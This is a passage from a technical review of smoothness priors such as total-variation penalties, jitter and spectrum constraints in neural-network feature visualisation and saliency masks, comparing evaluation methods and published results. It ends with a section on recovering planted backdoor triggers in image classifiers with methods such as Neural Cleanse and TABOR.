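Jitter suppresses patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's grid, but unlike a TV penalty, it does not penalise sharpness. A one-pixel checkerboard swaps black and white when it shifts by one pixel, so if a unit responds to it roughly linearly, the responses at the two positions cancel on average. A sharp outline stays sharp after the same shift. In an activation maximisation for "tree frog", Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures, whereas their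 TV penalty makes images blurrier. A fine texture that raises the score at any position can survive jitter but not a strong TV penalty. If a fine pattern persists under jitter, it is less likely to come from striding or pooling, though it could still be another kind of artefact.

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* have no TV penalty. Olah and colleagues combined jitter of up to 16 pixels with small rotations and changes of scale, and they ran the search on the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Write $z_f$ for the number the search adjusts at frequency $f$ and $w_f$ for a fixed scale, so that the corresponding wave in the image has strength $x_f = w_f z_f$. If $a$ is the activation and $\eta$ the step size, one plain gradient step changes the image by

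$$\Delta x_f = \eta\, w_f^2\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_f}$$

The scale $w_f$ enters twice, once when the gradient passes back to $z_f$ and once when $z_f$ becomes part of the image. In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With $w_f = 1/f$, the same gradient changes a wave of ten times the frequency by a hundredth as much. Olah and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step, so in their images the factor would be closer to a tenth.

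Like the filtered updates of Baust and colleagues, this scaling changes the route of the search but not the points where it can stop. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it counts as a regulariser. The activation kept improving slowly as they ran the search for longer, which suggests that the search had not converged. But with every other prior switched off, the scaling still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. They judged the resulting pictures much better, but warned that a fair comparison is hard because every method has its own settings. Their comparison helps show what each prior does to a picture, but it does not measure faithfulness.

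A prior can also come from how the image is generated. In the deep image prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky proposed in 2017, the image is the output of a second, untrained convolutional network, and the search adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. Such a network produces smooth, repeating structure more readily than noise, so it discourages noise without a TV penalty or training on photographs. With enough steps it can reproduce noise too, so the result depends on when the search stops, as it does with filtered updates.

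Priors learned from photographs can add their own structure to a recovered image. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their method, which used a smoothness penalty, with HOGgle, which Vondrick and colleagues had trained to reconstruct images from HOG, a hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in small cells. HOGgle's error was 66%, compared with 28% for their method. When Mahendran and Vedaldi later visualised HOG object detectors, HOGgle drew stronger and straighter edges, for example along the roof of a car. They suggest that these edges may come from HOGgle's dictionary of natural images. The two methods differ in more than their priors, but more natural-looking edges evidently did not guarantee a more accurate inversion.

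### Fixing the frequency spectrum

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that frequency scaling did not work well on newer networks. They used Olah's method to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and passes information between all of them. On average, the images had much more high-frequency content than real photographs. Frequency scaling slows the growth of fine patterns, but apparently not enough to keep them out. Older convolutional networks such as VGG did not show this problem.

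An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases. They chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly from phase. At each step, MACO also takes a random crop, on average about a quarter of the image, and adds a little random noise.

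MACO fixes the Fourier magnitudes of an image, which set the amount of fine detail, and the network influences only where that detail goes. Apart from small effects at the borders, the TV penalty at $\beta = 2$ depends only on these magnitudes, so it is the same for every image MACO can produce, and adding it to the objective would change nothing. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty still differs between images, because waves with aligned phases form sharp edges and waves with random phases form cloudy texture.

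Fel and colleagues compared MACO, frequency scaling and direct pixel optimisation on 500 classes and three newer networks. MACO's images were the closest to real photographs of the class, and they also transferred better to other classifiers. For images made from ResNetV2, one of the three networks, six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of those from frequency scaling.

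An ablation on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, suggests that much of the advantage comes from the crops and noise. FID, in the table below, measures how far the set of visualisations is from a set of real photographs, so lower is better.

| Method | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without transparency mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
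| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Frequency scaling | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Frequency scaling without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The transparency mask hides parts of the finished image that had small gradients during the search. With only the fixed spectrum left, MACO had a slightly worse FID than frequency scaling without its transformations, but it did better on another measure of closeness to real images. Fixing the spectrum seems to work well mainly when combined with crops and noise.

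The class score also fell by more than half as the images became more natural. Fel and colleagues conclude that near-natural images do not necessarily maximise the score. They also warn that realistic images need not explain a network well, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum. For example, if a network relied on an unusually fine texture, MACO could not give that texture more than the average amount of high-frequency content.

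### The TV penalty in vision transformers

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) extends the use of the TV penalty beyond convolutional networks, visualising features in 38 vision transformers. At each step, the program makes several copies of the image, alters them with random jitter, random changes to the colour channels and random noise at every pixel, and adds up the activations. The added noise, which the paper calls "Gaussian smoothing", averages the network's response over many nearby images rather than blurring the picture, so a pattern that works only at exact pixel values adds little to the total.

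Even with all these techniques, how readable the images were depended on which layers Ghiasi and colleagues visualised. In the attention layers, where patches exchange information, high-frequency patterns dominated the images at both early and deep layers. The images became readable when they visualised the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and have 3,072 features per patch instead of 768. They suggest that each feature in the smaller layers represents many concepts. If so, the noise comes partly from visualising the wrong layers, and a stronger penalty would only have hidden it.

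Pairing each visualisation with the real photographs that most activated the feature gives a check that does not depend on the prior. One optimised image looked like gravel. The photograph with the highest activation showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the feature was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. This is good evidence that the feature responds to gravel, but it does not show whether the feature also responds to finer detail that the penalty removed.

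Other methods for transformers leave out the smoothness penalty. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) instead combines jitter, colour changes, several altered copies per step, and a search that starts with a small central patch and zooms out in seven stages. It uses the same settings, tuned on a ResNet50, for every network.

More recent papers, such as *SALVE* (2025), still use the penalty. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses both a TV penalty and jitter, but real photographs provide most of the constraint.

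### Matching the activations of real photographs

To visualise a class, VITAL takes 50 photographs of it and records the activations in several layers. For each channel, it sorts the activations in each photograph from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists. It then adjusts the new image until the image's sorted activations match this average. Suppose a channel has four positions and the average list is 0, 0, 1, 5. An image that repeats the pattern that most activates the channel might have 5, 5, 5, 5. VITAL would penalise this repetition with a mean squared error of 16.5, whereas activation maximisation would reward it.

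For units inside the network, the 50 references are small patches that activate the unit strongly. The program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, so grass behind a bird does not appear in the picture of a beak feature.

The TV penalty has a weight of 0.000003 for these inner units. Görgün and colleagues say that the method already works reasonably without the penalty, and that adding it removes remaining noise and small artefacts. They apparently used no TV penalty for most of their class pictures. They show its effect only in example images, so we can't tell how much it contributes to their measured results.

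One experiment compared several priors on a vision transformer called ViT-L-32. The table shows how often the visualised network assigned the image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same.

| Method | Intended class, visualised network (%) | Intended class, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency scaling | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 24.9 | 17.5 |
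| *Plug-In Inversion* | 100.0 | 38.5 |
| VITAL | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | not given | 65.8 |

The visualised network assigned every image from *Plug-In Inversion* to its target class, but CLIP recognised more of VITAL's images. Agreement with the network and recognisability are therefore separate properties, as in the inversion sweep. On another transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images and only 64.8% of real photographs. Since generated images can score higher than real photographs, the CLIP score measures how typical an image looks rather than its faithfulness.

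The results for MACO also differ widely between teams. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images from a ResNet50, the same network recognised only 29.4% of them, far below the rates that Fel and colleagues reported for other classifiers on images from ResNetV2. The networks and image sizes differed, but each team found that its own method performed much better, and neither comparison shows how well a prior performs at its best settings.

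In a further experiment, Görgün and colleagues tested how much VITAL depends on its references by adding photographs from outside the class to the reference set. With 20 such photographs, the ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the intended class, but the rate for CLIP fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The ResNet50 had not changed, so the change in references caused the drop. Much of what a viewer recognises in these images can therefore come from the reference photographs, and the ResNet50's classifications don't show how much.

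Görgün and colleagues discuss a related problem with the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. VITAL produced a whole mushroom without the weighting by contribution, but only the cap and its colouring with it, apparently because the network used little else. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. The whole mushroom is easier to name but includes parts that the class score may not depend on.

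They also compared the images with the 50 real pictures that most activated each of 90 inner units. In pairwise comparisons, a VITAL image had the higher activation about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for MACO and 31% for frequency scaling. The images from MACO and frequency scaling were less readable and, in this test at least, usually activated the unit less than the real pictures did, although the search was supposed to maximise activation.

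### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's response

A visualisation faces a harder test when people must use it to predict how a unit will respond to new images. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants either optimised images or natural images that activated a unit, then asked which of two photographs would activate it more strongly. Natural images helped more. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) used two copies of one photograph with a different part covered in each, so participants had to predict how covering a part would affect the unit. Ghiasi and colleagues cite the Zimmermann study as evidence that natural examples may be more informative than optimised images. Both studies used images made by Olah's method, with frequency scaling and random transformations.

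Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-photograph test with 174 people and three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each person saw images from Olah's method, MACO images with or without the transparency mask, or no visualisation. People who saw either kind of MACO image chose correctly significantly more often than those who saw Olah's. They found no significant difference between Olah's images and no images, or between the two versions of MACO. The transformer was the hardest network to predict.

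This is stronger evidence than a preference, because answers can be checked against the network's response. But the units were all class scores. Someone who recognises a shark in the visualisation can guess that covering the shark will lower the score, without learning anything else about the network. MACO's advantage may therefore come largely from making the class easier to name.

In the first of two studies by Görgün and colleagues, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name and how well images for inner units matched real patches that activated the unit. They also described images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. The ratings for inner units favour VITAL because the method builds each image from the activations of similar patches. The free descriptions are a fairer test because participants had no label or reference, but they still measure whether people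 can recognise the class.

The second study used the covered-photograph test with 42 people and a ResNet50. For four classes, people answered 100% correctly with VITAL and with DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics, compared with 92.9% for MACO and 90.5% for frequency scaling. For nine inner units, they answered 95.2% correctly with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with frequency scaling. These percentages correspond to 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner units, so VITAL led MACO by three answers for the classes and eight for the inner units. Görgün and colleagues report no result for people who saw no visualisation, so it is unclear how much any of the images helped.

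This study is a useful addition to Fel and colleagues' because it tested inner units, for which participants could not rely on a class name. But none of these experiments compared images that differed only in a TV penalty. The methods also differed in their transformations, their use of real photographs or the space they searched. To measure the penalty's effect on prediction, researchers would have to vary its weight within one method and include units that respond to fine texture, where smoothing is most likely to mislead.

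## Deletion, insertion and localisation tests of smooth masks

Researchers can also test a saliency map without human participants by editing the photograph's pixels in the order the map ranks them and running the network again. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two usual scores in *RISE*. In the deletion test, which Wagner and colleagues used, a program removes the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability, and a smaller area is better. In the insertion test, the program starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. A larger area is better here because it reflects a faster rise in the class probability.

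Localisation tests compare the map with a box drawn by a person around the labelled object. They threshold the map and draw the tightest box around what remains. The usual ImageNet version counts an error unless the two boxes overlap on more than half of the area they cover together. The pointing game is less strict because it checks only the map's highest point.

### A speckled map that wins on deletion

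Suppose a picture has 10 by 10 cells, and the object fills a 4 by 5 block away from the border. A classifier gives the object's class a probability of 1 when the picture is complete. The probability falls by 0.05 for each object cell that the test removes. The boundaries created by removal also lower it, by 0.025 for each side where a removed cell meets a kept one, though it cannot fall below 0.

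A smooth map ranks the object's cells first. Removing ten of them as a 2 by 5 strip lowers the probability by 0.5 for the lost evidence and by 0.35 for the 14 cell sides around the strip, to 0.15. Removing the other ten lowers it to 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.065.

A speckled map ranks isolated background cells first. Ten of these cells have 40 sides in total, so removing them brings the probability to 0 while the whole object is still visible. If the remaining cells are removed in a checkerboard pattern, the probability stays at 0 and the score is 0.05. The speckled map scores better, although its first ten cells contain no evidence for the class.

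The problem shows up in the insertion test. After 20 cells, the smooth map has restored the whole object and the probability is 0.55, while the speckled map has restored only background and the probability is 0. The deletion result also depends on how strongly the classifier reacts to the edges. If each side lowers the probability by only 0.005, the area under the deletion curve is 0.093 for the smooth map and passes 0.16 within the first 20 cells for the speckled map.

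Real networks don't follow this rule, but they can react similarly to removal. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

### Removing the TV term from I-GOS

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, ran the comparison that the 2017 paper lacks. Their method, I-GOS, keeps sparsity and TV penalties in its objective but changes the search direction. It averages the gradients at about 20 points between the current mask and a mask that blurs the whole picture. The fully blurred picture is known to have a very low class score, so this average should be less likely to lead to a poor local minimum than the gradient at a single point. I-GOS also adds different random noise to the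 photograph at each point.

They then removed one component at a time, using the VGG19 classifier and masks at two resolutions.

| Version | Deletion, 224 by 224 | Insertion, 224 by 224 | Deletion, 28 by 28 | Insertion, 28 by 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| Without the TV term | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |
| Without added noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |

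Without the TV term, deletion improved slightly, but insertion fell by 29% at the fine resolution and 9% at the coarse one. Qi and colleagues conclude that the term is important for avoiding adversarial masks. Such masks often lower the score by changing irrelevant parts of the picture, so restoring only those parts does not bring the prediction back.

Only one component changed, so this is fairly direct evidence for the TV penalty. But insertion also favours connected regions. Qi and colleagues explain that coarse masks score higher because each step restores a larger piece of the picture with its context. A smooth mask at full resolution may have the same advantage over a speckled mask that covers equally important pixels. Smoothing the masks found without the TV term and repeating the insertion test would show how much of the drop in score comes from scattering alone.

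They also raised both the sparsity and TV weights by a factor of 100, at a resolution of 28 by 28. For I-GOS, the insertion score improved from 0.5418 to 0.5701, but the deletion score worsened from 0.0825 to 0.0899. With the original mask optimiser, both scores got worse. The benefit of stronger penalties therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the network. This experiment does not separate the effect of smoothness from that of sparsity.

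The TV term does not always prevent artefacts. Qi and colleagues show one failure in which the insertion curve stayed flat until the program had restored almost every pixel. Adding noise also affected the masks at full resolution. When noise was added for a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask covered the entire legs. Without noise, the mask was more adversarial, perhaps because breaking each leg was enough to lower the network's confidence. A mask that only breaks the legs may solve the deletion game, but it is a poor guide to what would suffice to keep the prediction.

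Qi and colleagues recommend using both scores together because insertion alone does not identify blurry masks. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) questions whether the two scores are enough. On a photograph of a rooster, its SHAPE map had a deletion area 76.66% smaller than Grad-CAM's and an insertion area almost 50% larger. Doing well on both scores rules out the trick in the numerical example, but both depend on the network's response to edited pictures.

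### Mask resolution

A coarse mask is also a smoothness prior, and it affects the deletion and insertion scores consistently. The table gives Qi and colleagues' results for the ResNet50 classifier, averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. "2017 mask" means their run of Fong and Vedaldi's method.

| Mask grid | 2017 mask, deletion | 2017 mask, insertion | I-GOS, deletion | I-GOS, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
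| 224 by 224 | 0.0468 | 0.4962 | 0.0420 | 0.5846 |
| 112 by 112 | 0.0746 | 0.5090 | 0.0704 | 0.5943 |
| 28 by 28 | 0.1151 | 0.5559 | 0.1059 | 0.5986 |
| 14 by 14 | 0.1557 | 0.5959 | 0.1387 | 0.6387 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.2259 | 0.6003 | 0.1607 | 0.6632 |

With both I-GOS and the older method, finer masks score better on deletion and coarser masks score better on insertion. I-GOS beats the older method at every resolution, but we can't tell from either score which resolution is most faithful. The test also changes with the mask's resolution, because Qi and colleagues remove and restore pixels on the mask's grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels in a 7 by 7 mask but only one pixel in a 224 by 224 mask.

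*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports the same trade-off for another method, which estimates how strongly the output depends on each patch. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the MobileNetV2 classifier, sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser grids did better on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because the edited pictures start close to the original, whereas the paper's insertion test starts from a black picture. This is a reasonable objection to insertion, but an edited picture can be close to a photograph and still be unnatural, as with adversarial perturbations.

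### A penalty that follows the photograph's edges

*iGOS++* (2020) extends I-GOS in two ways. It optimises preservation as well as deletion, and it replaces the ordinary TV penalty with a bilateral one. In outline, the new penalty is

$$\sum_u w(u)\,\lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta$$

where the weight $w(u)$ is large in flat parts of the photograph and small where the photograph has a strong edge. If the weight along an object's contour is a tenth of its value elsewhere, a mask boundary on the contour costs a tenth as much as the same boundary across a plain background. The mask can then follow thin parts without a high penalty.

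Lowering the total-variation penalty at edges in the photograph assumes that the boundaries of the network's evidence are likely to coincide with those edges. A mask may follow an object's outline because the penalty is lower there. Fur, gravel and similar textures are also full of edges, so the penalty may suppress speckle less in those areas.

In the paper, removing the smoothness term improved deletion and worsened insertion, as in the I-GOS ablation. But the paper compared the bilateral penalty with ordinary TV only by eye, on one image. We therefore know that some smoothness term affects the scores, but not whether making the mask follow the photograph's edges helps.

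*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the same group, reports insertion scores of 73% for iGOS++ at 7 by 7 and 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. The earlier scores it cites are 66% and 59%. Much of this gain may come from the new objective, which directly maximises the class score of the preserved region, nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures.

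The group also applied iGOS++ to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The network had been trained on more than 10,000 images, but some of the masks highlighted printed characters, such as the letter "R", instead of anything in the chest. Grad-CAM, which produces much coarser maps, highlighted only the chest area in general. A localisation test against the lungs would have counted these iGOS++ masks as errors, even though they revealed a plausible fault in the network.

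The group then cleaned the data to see whether the classifier improved. According to the abstract, both precision and recall rose, but the paper's results show a gain only in recall (the share of actual cases that the network detects), not in precision (the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct). This partly supports the group's diagnosis of the classifier's problem. The X-ray experiment also shows that fine masks are useful when the evidence is small, but it doesn't show that the TV term helps, since it did not compare masks with and without the term.

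### Networks that predict the mask

Dabkowski and Gal train a second network to produce a mask in a single pass, instead of running a new search for each photograph. The mask must succeed at both preservation and deletion. The objective also includes an area penalty and a TV penalty with $\beta = 2$. During training, they replace the removed parts with a heavy blur half the time and with a random colour plus noise the other half, so the network cannot rely on one kind of removal.

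*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* argues that a mask optimised for one photograph overfits to it and needs a large TV penalty, which blurs the result. A network that must work on many photographs has less opportunity to exploit the peculiarities of one, though the paper acknowledges that it could still learn adversarial masks in principle. The trained network is therefore another prior, but the paper also keeps the TV penalty and reports no results without it.

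Dabkowski and Gal's masks had a localisation error of 36.9% for GoogLeNet, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's and 46.3% for a box in the centre of the picture. The improvement may partly reflect what the masking network learned about objects. When every training example came with its correct label, the network ignored the label and masked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal corrected this by giving it a false label 30% of the time and penalising any mask it produced in those cases. Even so, a network that has learned where objects usually end can draw good outlines without showing which parts the classifier used.

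Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) use TV in a more recent method of this kind, described in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*. They train a small network to predict binary masks for ResNet-18. The masked photograph must reproduce the original's activations at five layers and its predicted probabilities, and must keep the same class when the background is changed at random. Their penalty is the per-axis version with $\beta = 1$, which on a binary mask counts the pixel sides along the outline.

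Suhail and colleagues did not measure the effect of this penalty. They changed the area and TV weights together and showed the resulting pictures, but gave no deletion, insertion or localisation scores. The mask kept only a small, localised region under heavy weights and grew to include an entire dog under lighter ones. The size of a mask is therefore weak evidence of how much of an object the classifier uses.

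### Why object-shaped maps localise well

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog entirely from its head, and the head fills a fifth of the box around the dog. A map that selects exactly the head has an overlap of 0.2 with the box, so the localisation test counts it as an error. If smoothing spreads the map over the whole dog, the map passes the test but is less faithful to what the classifier uses.

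The evidence a classifier needs to recognise an object can differ greatly from the object itself. In one of Dabkowski and Gal's photographs, a small region with parts of a seal's face and whiskers was enough to make the classifier more than 90% confident. Evidence can also lie outside the object, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a network that recognises a car partly from the road. A saliency map that correctly includes the road scores worse on localisation against a box around the car.

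Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, provide experimental evidence that better localisation does not necessarily mean better explanation. They trained some mask-predicting networks against one fixed ResNet-50 and others against a pool of classifiers that kept training on masked pictures. Masks made for the pool show regions that any of many classifiers might use, and Phang and colleagues warn that these masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Yet in the basic comparison their localisation error was 33.4%, against 35.7% for the masks made for the fixed classifier.

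On a score that uses the classifier's own response, the order reversed. This score, which Dabkowski and Gal proposed, crops the photograph to the tightest box around the mask, enlarges the crop and measures the class probability $p$. If the crop covers a fraction $a$ of the picture, the score is

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

Lower scores are better. The masks for the fixed classifier scored 0.07 and those for the pool scored 0.13, but a mask that always kept the central half of the picture scored −0.09, better than either. Cropping avoids artificial holes, but a mask that contains no information about the particular photograph can still score well.

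The choice of TV weight is also a problem. Phang and colleagues searched over weights from 0 to 0.05 and chose the settings with the lowest localisation error, so they tuned the smoothness of the masks to boxes that people had drawn. The selected weight was zero for one of their configurations. They also credit two earlier papers, by Fong and Vedaldi and by Dabkowski and Gal, with finding TV crucial for avoiding adversarial artefacts, though neither paper reports a test of this.

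### Different replacements, different verdicts

Every deletion test has to put something in place of the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant grey for deletion and a blur for insertion. They chose blur for insertion because restoring an oval region on a plain canvas could lead the network to see a balloon. They rejected it for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". A test with that aim may also give a map a better score for creating artefacts.

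Qi and colleagues instead used the same heavily blurred picture for both the deletion and insertion tests, since the weaker blur in the original test did not always remove the network's confidence. The I-GOS search also uses a blurred picture as its replacement, which favours I-GOS over methods that never optimise against blur. A benchmark's result can therefore depend on whether its replacement matches the one used by the explanation method.

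Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of replacement on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 samples. None used a TV mask, so the study provides evidence about the tests but not about smoothing. The table gives deletion scores for three methods and for a random order.

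| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across layers. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Attention masking drops a patch from the transformer's computation, so the network has no artificial square to react to. The black and white values were outside the range of intensities in the test scans.

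With black squares, even the best method beat random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beat random removal by 0.095, and the two leading methods beat it by 0.176. The black squares apparently disrupted the network so much that their positions hardly mattered. Researchers who tested only with black squares could have concluded that none of these methods was much use.

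Poolpol and colleagues also say that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker, at least for the two leading methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, which led in every column with overlapping confidence intervals. The amount of the image removed made a similar difference. The two methods tied at 0.336 over the whole attention-masking curve, but over the first 30% Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, again with overlapping intervals. The study lists the size of the removed patches as another known influence but did not vary it.

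Another way to deal with unnatural pictures is to train a new classifier on them. Phang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training photographs and trained new ResNet-50 networks on what remained. Accuracy fell steeply as they removed more pixels, so the masks had covered useful information. But masks made for a pool of classifiers lowered accuracy more than masks made for a single fixed classifier. Retraining measures how much information about the class remains in the pictures, which may differ from the information the original network used.

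## Tests in which the pattern the network uses was planted

Deletion and retraining tests have no known correct answer to compare against, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier trained on ordinary photographs depends on. Researchers can create one by training a network to depend on a pattern they choose. They stamp a small pattern, called a trigger, on some of the training pictures and relabel those pictures as a chosen target class. After training, the network classifies pictures without the trigger normally but assigns almost any picture with it to the target class. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan, and they study it because a dishonest supplier could hand over a network that contains one.

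The researcher then runs a recovery method on the network, without giving it the planted pattern, and compares the result with that pattern. If adding a smoothness prior brings the two closer together, the prior has improved faithfulness for that pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the network may have learned to use only part of the planted pattern.

### Recovery with a sparsity penalty alone

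Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for a mask $m$ and a colour pattern $\Delta$ together. Here a mask value of 1 means that the pattern replaces the pixel, and 0 leaves the pixel alone:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the network assigns the altered picture to the target class $y_t$. The same mask and pattern must work on many clean pictures, whereas a saliency mask is fitted to one photograph. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the altered pictures are assigned to the target class. Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class and flag any class whose mask is unusually small, because a backdoor lets a small change move a picture into the target class.

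The objective has a sparsity penalty but no smoothness penalty. The table gives the sum of the mask values, which for a planted trigger equals the number of pixels in the trigger.

| Network | Planted trigger | Planted size | Recovered size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | White square | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs | White square | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube faces | White square | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
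| Public figures' faces | White square | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | Text and symbol | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly similar, so a sparsity penalty alone was enough to find a compact square. Wang and colleagues suggest that some pixels were missing because the network may not have learned the exact shape, and because the penalty drops pixels that the network doesn't need.

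The attack on the last two networks designs the trigger to excite particular internal units. In these networks, the recovered pattern differed from the planted trigger in position and appearance, but it still set off the backdoor. Wang and colleagues think this kind of attack also affects other units, so that many patterns work and the search finds the smallest.

In a further test on Trojan Square, Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of units in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The search had therefore found a pattern the network responds to, but not the whole mechanism behind the planted trigger.

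Wang and colleagues also planted squares of randomly coloured pixels, and their method detected the backdoor in all four networks they tried. It also worked on traffic-sign networks with triggers in other shapes, including a checkerboard. A TV penalty would have counted heavily against these patterns, but the search did not use one. However, for these tests they report whether the method flagged the right class, not how closely the recovered pattern matched the planted one.

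Large triggers were harder to detect. On traffic signs, detection failed once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, because its mask was no longer smaller than the masks for clean classes.

### TABOR's penalties on scattered and oversized triggers

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at what this kind of search returns when it goes wrong. They trained one clean traffic-sign classifier and one with a backdoor, and found that the false triggers were often either extremely scattered or much too large. They therefore added penalties against both:

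$$\lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(\Delta') + \lambda_3 s(m) + \lambda_4 s(\Delta'), \qquad \Delta' = (1-m)\,\Delta$$

$E$ is the elastic net, the sum of the L1 and L2 norms, which penalises size. $\Delta'$ is the part of the colour pattern that lies outside the mask. The smoothness measure $s$ is the per-axis TV penalty with $\beta = 2$. Where the mask equals 1, $\Delta'$ is zero, so the penalty does not apply to the colours inside the trigger and is no higher for a square of random colours than for a white one.

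Two more terms are unrelated to smoothness. One requires the network to classify the picture correctly when the trigger's region is blank, which rules out triggers that work by covering the main object. The other requires the trigger to produce the target class without the rest of the picture.

Guo and colleagues planted squares and Firefox logos in the corners of pictures, at five sizes and two positions for each shape. They measured precision (the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger), recall (the share of the planted trigger that the mask covers) and their harmonic mean, F1. The averages below are calculated from their individual results, with ten networks in each row.

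| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse, F1 | TABOR, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square, traffic signs | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Firefox logo, traffic signs | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Square, ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Firefox logo, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Undefined scores count as zero here. One published score for Neural Cleanse is 0.616, but its precision and recall imply about 0.06, so the table uses the lower figure.

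TABOR did better in every row, and it did better on squares than on logos. A penalty that favours compact patches with simple outlines should have this effect, but logos also have more complicated colours, and the penalty is only one of several changes. For the logos on ImageNet, TABOR's average precision was 0.74 and its average recall only 0.13, so the recovered masks mostly lay on the logo but covered about an eighth of it. The recovery may have been poor, or the network may have needed only that part of the logo, and F1 does not distinguish between the two.

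F1 also heavily rewards a compact shape in the right place. Suppose a program was given the correct corner of the traffic-sign pictures and always returned a 10 by 10 square there, without using the network any further. If the planted squares, which range from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels, sit flush in that corner, the program would average 0.76, almost the same as TABOR. Finding the corner is an achievement, but it is hard to tell from the score whether the recovered shape came from the network or from the prior.

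### How much the smoothness term contributed

Guo and colleagues did not test TABOR with only the smoothness term removed. That term's weight was a tenth of the weight on the mask's size for traffic signs and a thousandth for ImageNet, so it was probably weak, especially on ImageNet.

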